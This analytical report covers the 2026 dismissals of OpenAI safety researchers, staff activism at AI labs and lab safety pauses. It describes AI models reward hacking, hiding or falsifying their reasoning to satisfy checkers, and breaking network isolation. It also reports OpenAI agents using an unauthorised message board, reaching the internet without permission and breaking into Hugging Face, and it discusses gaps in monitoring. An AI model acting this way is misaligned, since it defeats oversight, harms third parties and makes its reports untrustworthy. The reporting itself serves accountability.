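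Korbak and colleagues published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council on 8 October. They denied being the source of the article in The Information and said they did not know who was. They added that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their attempt to get labs to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. This is plausible, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also worried publicly about starting a race towards such designs.

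The three wrote that they had acted within the mandates of their jobs. They said OpenAI had never handled an investigation like the one into Hugging Face, and "internal policies were being developed in real time". They said Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked. The executive's emails appeared alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about somebody sharing a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had put this accusation to them, so they had not been able to answer it.

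They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and those elsewhere. As part of the last request, they asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. They wrote that the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and never has, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They expressed agreement on monitorability and outside assessors, but declined to describe the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters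 private and they thought a public exchange would be unproductive.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. OpenAI told KJZZ that all three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the sole reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. Wang says access was the only ground she heard, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

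| Person | Employer's stated ground | Employee's account | What both sides accept | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | She resigned, and her email was unfit for a manager | Google fired her over a critical paper and her complaints | She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her job at once | Whether Google would have enforced its review rules against a more welcome paper |
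| Mitchell | She moved confidential files out of the company | She was raising concerns about discrimination and Gebru's treatment | She had criticised Google openly | What the files contained, and whether others who copied such files kept their jobs |
| Aschenbrenner | He leaked information | He shared a harmless document, and his memo to the board cost him his job | He took security concerns to the board | Whether the memo turned a warning into a dismissal |
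| Izmailov | He leaked information | No detailed public account | OpenAI dismissed him | What he allegedly leaked |
| Korbak and Balesni | They mishandled sensitive information | They talked to outsiders because their jobs required it | They were in contact with an outside researcher | What information he received, if any, and which rule forbade it |
| Wang | She mishandled sensitive information | She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it | She had access to an executive's inbox | What she did wrong, if the access itself was acceptable |

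### Did advocacy cost them their jobs?

Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to the newsletter thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. All three had recently expressed alarm in public about where AI was heading and had been central to OpenAI's most prominent safety efforts of the summer.

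Most of this evidence fits both explanations. An investigator tracing a leak about monitorability would naturally start with the people who worked on it, whatever their opinions. Staff who deal with outside assessors are more likely than other employees both to criticise the company and to be suspected of sharing too much. The absence of written reasons also fits both explanations, because a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible even when its case is good.

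Some facts count against the view that the dismissals were simply a purge of critics. According to the researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed the summer's petition for slower AI development, and nobody has reported that the company acted against the other signatories. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Security officers also questioned other people about the leak.

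OpenAI also had legitimate secrets to protect. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, it told employees to share information with them but excluded model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. A committed safety researcher could agree that sending a secret architecture to an outsider through a private app would be serious misconduct. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. But Korbak's job was to help METR examine internal records, so for someone in his position, whether sharing something was misconduct depended on authorisation as well as content.

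OpenAI's account also has gaps. It gave Korbak a reason involving METR, then told a journalist about a pattern of misconduct without mentioning METR. It says the letter leaves out the worst of the breach, but the three say OpenAI has not told them what that was. Privacy would justify keeping the details from the public, but not from the people concerned. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly.

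Selective enforcement is an explanation between these two. The employee broke a real rule, but managers impose the full penalty only on people they find troublesome. Gebru's colleagues made this kind of complaint about the two-week deadline. If OpenAI enforced its rules selectively in 2026, it could truthfully cite a broken rule, and the researchers would still be right that they lost their jobs because of their advocacy.

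Balesni has suggested a more innocent explanation, writing that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Some anxiety about spies would have been understandable, because authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, Free Press Journal reported.

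Those who suspect a pretext often point to OpenAI's past. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. Besides Aschenbrenner, those who share her suspicion could also cite Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, an accusation she calls false. Those cases are also in dispute. They are a good reason to ask OpenAI for better evidence, but they don't show what happened in September.

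The following would help to decide the matter:

- **The policy in force that summer.** If OpenAI had already forbidden unapproved apps, or required permission for each contact, its reference to "clear policies" would hold up. It would not if the company wrote the rule afterwards.
- **Balesni's authorisation and the text he sent.** Comparing them would show whether he went further than OpenAI had allowed.
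- **IT requests and email logs.** These would show whether Wang had asked to lose her access almost a year earlier, as she says, and how often she opened the executive's messages.
- **The treatment of comparable staff.** If engineers who discussed sensitive work with suppliers on Signal got a reminder or a warning, selective enforcement becomes much more likely.
- **Messages between the people who made the decision.** References to the researchers' criticism would be the most direct evidence of motive.

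Korbak calls disappearing messages a "best practice" for security in Silicon Valley. The setting does protect secrets if somebody steals a phone, but it also deleted messages that might have cleared him. The company's own records may be difficult to obtain as well. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, part of a suit filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. By the start of December, no court or independent investigator seems to have published a finding on the dismissals.

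### What a fair procedure would contain

James Reason's idea of a just culture, which separates blameless from blameworthy acts, can be used to judge the procedure without knowing who is right. Reason recommended asking whether the person had a workable and intelligible rule to follow. He also used a substitution test, in which he considered whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that position. If several of Korbak's colleagues would also have used Signal to talk to an investigator whom METR had hired, then firing him would not fix the cause of the problem. A penalty makes more sense if they would all have known better.

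A fair procedure for a safety researcher would contain at least four things:

1. **A known rule.** Staff can read, before they act, which outsiders they may talk to, about what and through which channels.
2. **Stated reasons.** The employee learns in writing what she did, when she did it and which rule she broke, and can reply before anyone decides.
3. **An independent reviewer.** Someone whose work the employee has not criticised checks the evidence and asks how the company treated similar cases.
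4. **An appeal.** The employee can take the decision to people who did not make it and who have the power to reverse it.

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had a known rule. By the researchers' account, the company gave no useful reason, because an oral remark about how someone communicated with METR is too vague to answer. OpenAI has not mentioned a reviewer from outside management, though the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, could have appointed one. The Safety Advisory Group is less suitable because management chooses its members. The letter to the three bodies was the closest thing to an appeal, and the published answer came from research leaders.

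Employers have reasons to avoid this kind of procedure. In California they can usually dismiss staff without giving any reason, and a detailed reason gives a former employee something to dispute in court. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned this from Aschenbrenner's case, where giving an explicit reason made the company look worse. A suspected leaker with access to model designs is also a danger during an inquiry. But a company can suspend someone's access on the first day and decide about the job later, as Google did with Mitchell. A procedure can also protect confidential material by showing it to the reviewer but not to the public.

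### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

In October, OpenAI investigated a suspected breach of confidentiality and dismissed the people it held responsible. Everyone at the company knew, and the dismissals probably made staff more careful with secrets.

The dismissals may also have weakened an unwritten norm. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe an OpenAI where people disagreed openly and drew on outside experts. A colleague who wants to stay out of trouble now has to work out what the three did wrong. If OpenAI had said that they sent a specific document to someone without permission, she could avoid doing that and carry on as before. Since it didn't, she may avoid everything they were known for, including calls to METR, awkward questions about monitorability and critical posts. Most of these are optional, so she can stop without anyone noticing.

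This effect does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Even if all three committed a serious breach, colleagues who don't know what it was will avoid some conduct that the rule allows. OpenAI's assurance about good-faith mistakes doesn't help them much, because all three say they acted in good faith.

The evidence that staff have become more afraid is thin. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, though he is also someone they might confide in. In October thezvi noticed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Fear would explain this, but so would ordinary caution about discussing a colleague's dismissal. Some of the reluctance may be older. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research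 about the risks of AGI, which he blamed on the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff.

OpenAI partly settled the question about outside contacts on 16 November, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo disclosed that its assessors can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

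These terms are clearer than whatever applied in the summer, and an approved employee now knows that talking to Apollo is part of her job. They do much less for a worried engineer who is not on the list, because OpenAI will learn that she came forward before she has said anything important. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

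After the Journal's report, Wang said she was worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. If hardly anyone outside the approved list approaches them, the assessors will find it very hard to tell whether staff have nothing to report or don't want OpenAI to know that they reported it.

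## Staff acting together to change company policy

A lab can easily identify an engineer who approaches an assessor alone, but it would damage itself by dismissing several hundred people who sign the same letter. Since 2023, staff have acted together to bring back a chief executive, oppose military contracts and ask for slower AI development, with mixed results.

### Why a lab might listen

Few people can train the largest models, so those who can have bargaining power and command high pay. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that bidding pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Less famous researchers are expensive too. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay the start-up Contextual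 AI about $100 million to hire more than 20 of its researchers and license its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). That is nearly $5 million per researcher, though some of the money paid for the technology.

Labs also need a constant supply of recruits. Fortune (2026) published estimates from the firm Zeki that the number of researchers and engineers grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. A public row can put off people a lab growing this fast still needs to hire. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the companies fear that their own staff will conclude they are "the bad guys". Staff are also more believable than their employers. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, points out that people can reasonably suspect an AI company of marketing when it warns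 about its own technology, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation post made the subject central to public conversation.

Rapid growth can also weaken staff's ability to act together. At a growth rate of 152% a year, about 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers would have arrived within the past year, even if nobody had left. These newer staff have had little time to learn which colleagues would join a protest.

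Share ownership also limits collective action by staff. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so a halt to training could now reduce the savings of the people best able to force one. But researchers who can sell their shares can also afford to leave. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. An organiser who asked hundreds of colleagues to do the same would probably find few volunteers.

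Many researchers also chose their lab because they trusted it more than the others. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a good case for staying in the race in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit the people who want to be at the frontier. A lab can therefore lose talent to its competitors by being cautious as well as by being reckless.

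In London, employment contracts make it harder for staff to threaten to join a rival. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that DeepMind often barred people on high-profile projects from working for competitors for six months, and could bar senior researchers for a year. Some received full pay while they waited. California bans noncompete terms like these, but British courts enforce them if they are reasonable.

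Automation may be the most important limit on staff leverage. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. For now this may give engineers more leverage, since the company loses more work when one walks out. But they will lose that leverage if the models learn to do the job alone. Zvi writes in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts after a METR report in November on how fast AI is accelerating AI research, but he warns against treating those forecasts as certain.

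### How staff defeated OpenAI's board

Staff first used this power in November 2023, against OpenAI's board. The directors had removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and it existed so that it could overrule management for the sake of the mission. About 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign, and threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

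The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but they also needed staff to keep working for his replacement. If all the staff leave, the board has very little left to control, and later lab directors know this.

The 95% of staff who signed the letter may have had reasons other than opposition to safety. The directors had explained very little in public, staff were loyal to Altman, and many of them expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some people who worried about the technology also disliked how the board had acted. Jan Leike called on the directors to resign, but according to Transformer, he, Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appear not to have signed the letter.

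Whether the directors were enforcing a safety norm is also debatable. They reportedly complained that Altman had misled them, most notably by giving one director the false impression that a second wanted a third removed. Nobody has shown that a particular dangerous model prompted them to act. Still, directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive deceives them, so honesty towards the board is one of the norms the others depend on.

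In March 2024 an investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Staff had earlier acted together to bring him back to the company, but The Washington Post reported that the investigation gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. An individual with evidence against Altman therefore had no safe way to present it.

### The Pentagon's terms

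Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected.

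Anthropic's leaders themselves decided to refuse. Staff seem to have had more influence afterwards, because Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. She gives no details, so it is unclear whether they blocked particular concessions or only made executives nervous about offering them.

On 27 April, organisers published a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. More than 600 employees signed it, many of them from DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes two of their reasons, that AI systems can centralise power and that they make mistakes. Google signed a deal that month anyway. According to Common Dreams, the deal gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions by the government and requires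 it to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, messaging the chief executive directly and writing a framework that nobody evaluated. Dean did sign a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner left because he thought the restrictions in Google's contract were even weaker than those in OpenAI's. He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. But he had no reason to invent the outcome, and he admits in a preface that he can't claim to have won.

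Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The company also adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both prohibitions in February 2025, as Turner recounts in Transformer, so by 2026 his colleagues could no longer accuse the company of breaking its own published rule. The Pentagon also had other suppliers by then, so a refusal would have lost Google a customer without keeping AI out of classified work.

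### *Pacing the Frontier*

The summer 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development, collected 1,386 signatures. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI, or about 28%. The share of all staff who signed is uncertain. If it was 8 to 10%, the frontier labs would have about 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total. The share would be higher among researchers if they signed more readily than other staff, and tiny if the total included everyone at Google. A tenth of the staff could seriously disrupt a lab if it included enough of the people who know how to train its models.

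The petition's language spread. The dismissed researchers credit their colleague Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense, and Dario Amodei called his September proposal for slowing the industry "We Must Pace the Frontier". On 12 September Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman promoted the proposal on X.

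It is much less clear whether the petition caused any of this. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon had resigned in September, and either event could have pushed the executives in the same direction. The signatures probably made it easier for executives to agree in public, since they could expect support from many of their own staff.

The companies have done less about the speed itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that this followed a research model breaking through its network isolation. Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026) reports that both labs have since continued to train increasingly powerful systems.

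### A donation and a change of policy

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some of the company's researchers had criticised openly. By the start of October 2026 he had scrapped the plan. Staff pressure is a plausible cause, but Curi does not report Brockman's reason.

She found a similar pattern in OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed AI regulation and candidates who supported it, but then backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring about this change. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company debated a lot internally, but that what it saw in its own technology determined its positions.

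Both accounts may be right, though each side has a reason to prefer its own. Researchers want colleagues to believe that speaking up works, and a company negotiating with governments doesn't want to look as though its staff control it. Curi gives a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. In that case staff may have affected the timing more than the direction.

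### Anthropic's draft bill

Staff can object only to what they know about. In the autumn of 2026 people outside Anthropic obtained the text of a federal AI bill that the company had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

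The draft would also have stopped states from requiring labs to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. It was unclear whether states could still halt a model, because a clause listed that power among those they would lose, but the leaked text did not connect the clause to the part that overrides state law. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* added that the bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake.

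Wiblin, who set out these objections in detail, found Anthropic's motive understandable because officials hostile to the company could use a broad power to stop training to extract political concessions. But he argued that, given that concern, Anthropic should have left the power with the states, or at least let state attorneys general go to the same court. As drafted, the bill would in practice have left Anthropic to decide whether the risk of losing control of a model had become too high.

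Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, attributing the problem to communication. The company promised to rewrite the part on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches. By early November it had not offered to let states stop training. The company had already promised these changes when Wiblin urged its staff to speak up, so they are better evidence that public criticism works than that staff pressure does. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since set out five elements he thinks AI legislation needs.

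### The gagging clause at Google DeepMind

Wiblin's essay, which 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) dates to 3 November, also accused Google of a scandal, which the *Archive* describes as "fresh clauses gagging staff". This appears to refer to a term in British DeepMind contracts that bans employees from criticising Google for life.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left in October over Google's military work, had agreed to the clause in 2024. He says he challenged it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed. On 21 October he posted its text, and the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned for similar reasons and was ignoring the ban. Colleagues then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime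 Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also said it had recently removed the lifelong part for new recruits, but current staff's contracts still have the old wording. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* says the executive was responding to the internal discussion, so this is the clearest case in 2026 of staff causing a change. The change for new recruits is harder to attribute to staff, because "recently" could mean before the protest.

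Google also gave up very little by dropping its threat. British law already voids any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure, and one employee thought the clause was really meant to intimidate people. The Pentagon contract, by contrast, brought in money and government goodwill.

### Models that staff don't want to release

The dispute that became public on 24 November concerned the labs' main business. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some bypassed safeguards to score higher in training, and others hid or falsified their reasoning to satisfy the people checking it.

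Staff disagreed about what to demand. Some wanted the labs to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders access only through products for areas such as science and business. Others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Several also said that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

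The companies would have to give up much more to meet some of these demands than others. A lab that kept a model to itself would lose sales but could still use the model to build the next one. Unreleased models can also be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on them, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A halt to training would deal with that danger but would also mean giving up the race, at least for a time.

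Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The debates had not led to a formal decision at either company, and neither credited staff pressure for its actions. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price that morning, before regular trading opened. The fall could have had other causes. But if such reports do lower the share price, staff at a listed company have a new way to pressure executives, though they lose some of their own money each time they use it.

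### A union of researchers

In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain voted to form a union over Google's military contracts. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, wrote that it would be the first union at any frontier lab. The blog Astral Codex Ten later made a broader proposal for safety-minded employees at American labs who would rather stay than resign. The same post also advises people who want to leave or blow the whistle. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who want to organise.

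The argument runs as follows:

1. Labour law already protects informal joint action over working conditions, even by two people.
2. Many safety demands are also about working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers and the size of safety teams. So is resistance to AI that automates AI research, since it could replace the researchers.
3. If a demand has nothing to do with working conditions, the company may legally fire people for striking over it. But it can hardly afford to, because good researchers are so difficult to replace.
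4. A small, informal organisation would therefore be enough to make a lab negotiate.

The most original part of the proposal is about deals between companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model that does more of its reasoning where people can't read it, because Anthropic will do so otherwise. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse the same work. If both groups agreed, neither company would have to fear the other gaining an advantage. This answers Karnofsky's objection better than a protest at one lab could. Such an organisation could also make a company's promises more credible, because someone inside would complain if the company broke them.

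The proposal has legal weaknesses, which are partly acknowledged in its footnotes. Official unions get more protection from competition law than informal groups do, but they face closer legal scrutiny over whether they stick to working conditions. An informal group is therefore easier to start but less protected when it tries to make deals between companies. The post acknowledges that its own example may be borderline legal, particularly if the two chief executives had quietly arranged it. Companies may also replace workers during a strike, which will become easier as their models improve.

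A deal between two labs would not bind Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Karnofsky's point about recruitment also applies, since researchers who dislike the agreement could move to a lab without one.

Another difficulty is that a union represents what its members want, and they may not want caution. OpenAI's staff were most united in November 2023, when they brought back Sam Altman after the board had removed him as CEO. A union might have brought him back even sooner. If most people in a lab want to protect their shares or beat a competitor, a union could bind the safety staff to decisions they disagree with. Organisers can reduce this problem by admitting only people who accept the group's aims, which is roughly what the proposal describes. Such a group would be more reliable on safety, but it could not claim to speak for all staff.

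### Safety norms and political preferences

Most of these campaigns had a safety reason and a political one at the same time.

| Demand | Safety reason | Political or personal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstate Altman | Hard to find, unless a collapse would have sent staff to a less careful owner | Loyalty, jobs and shares |
| Refuse classified military work | Models make mistakes, and the customer can have their safety settings changed | Opposition to war, surveillance or the current government |
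| Slow AI development | Researchers need time to learn how to control the models | Support for stronger government or international control |
| Cancel Brockman's donation | The group's politics could weaken safety laws | The money could affect who wins elections |
| Let states halt a model | A second authority could act if the federal one doesn't | Distrust of the Trump administration |
| Drop the gagging clause | The public hears warnings sooner | Freedom to criticise military contracts |

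One way to separate safety reasons from political ones is to ask whether someone with the opposite politics could still support the demand. An engineer who approves of the American military could reasonably object to giving it a model that makes mistakes in choosing targets. *Why I left Google DeepMind* begins with Turner's opposition to Google's part in immigration enforcement, which she would have less reason to share. His account therefore contains both a safety norm and a political preference, and he doesn't pretend otherwise. Readers on one forum disagreed about whether a post with such opinions belonged on its front page. One defender replied that Turner would have had to censor himself to leave them out.

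The case for slowing down passes this test more easily, because people of any party can want researchers to be able to control what they build. But Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX", and two Democratic members of Congress took up the November warnings within a day. So a demand can become partisan after staff have made it, which is the danger that concerned people who want to keep safety separate from other causes.

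In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had long believed AI would be catastrophic, and that an organised ideological network helped him time and publicise his exit. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. If Goertzel is right about the network, the wave of support for Coxon is weaker evidence that neutral observers had become alarmed. The network's help doesn't show that the warning was wrong, and any group of employees that wants to change a company's policy has to organise. The same criticism would be more serious for *Pacing the Frontier* if nearly all its signatories came from one community, but a list of names alone can't show whether they did.

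The staff campaigns have made the labs look unreliable in Washington. Policymakers complained to Curi that the companies opposed a proposal at one moment and supported it at another, and a source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Listening to staff can therefore weaken a company's influence over new laws, which gives executives a reason to draft the next bill without telling employees.

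## What labs did when safety was costly

An executive gives up very little by publicly agreeing with a worried employee. A lab that halts a training run loses computing power, researchers' time and perhaps its lead over competitors, so the pauses of 2026 are better evidence of which norms constrain labs. A pause is stronger evidence if it came before anyone was harmed, because most companies would stop to repair damage whatever their culture.

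### Anthropic's spring

The best examples of prevention come from Anthropic, which acted months before any incident became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because staff had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its rewards without doing the task. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks a model practises on, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and reinstated those only after fixing them.

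That month Anthropic's security team also redirected much of the company. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer. Gizmodo noted that this began around the time Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

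To test whether the work on training environments had mattered, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that staff had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other companies' infrastructure and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This suggests the clean-up prevented some misbehaviour, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself and says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

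No outsider had demanded any of this, and Anthropic doesn't cite a rule that required it. But its motives were mixed. The company feared that well-resourced attackers would target Mythos, and any business would protect such a valuable asset. It also published this account on 31 August, when it badly needed to look careful. The account does include embarrassing details. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The spring effort also largely overlooked safety tests run by outside companies, where Anthropic's own incidents happened.

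### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen one agent using an unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board, so they fixed the problems they knew about. The tests then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

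Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the intrusion. OpenAI was quick to admit its part once it understood what had happened, but by then staying silent would have been very risky.

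Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. It is unclear whether the team that saw the activity in May tried to alert anyone senior. If it did, OpenAI fitted Ron Westrum's description of a bureaucratic organisation, which neglects people who report problems. If it didn't, staff may have stopped seeing such behaviour as a breach. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, which suggests that staff could not easily have answered those questions before.

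OpenAI also had a monitoring system but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In August it explained that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly large training runs and internal use of its best models. This judgement about where to use computing power turned out to be wrong.

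*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days' work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the week before OpenAI's disclosure, so the report is much better evidence about the models than about OpenAI's managers. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to trace the causes of such behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

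### The August pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

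The rule that required the pause is hard to identify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required it to slow down Astra, which the company thought might have reached the Critical threshold. But Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI did not reach that view until 7 August. The framework had no threshold for what happened at Hugging Face. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research subjects that did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

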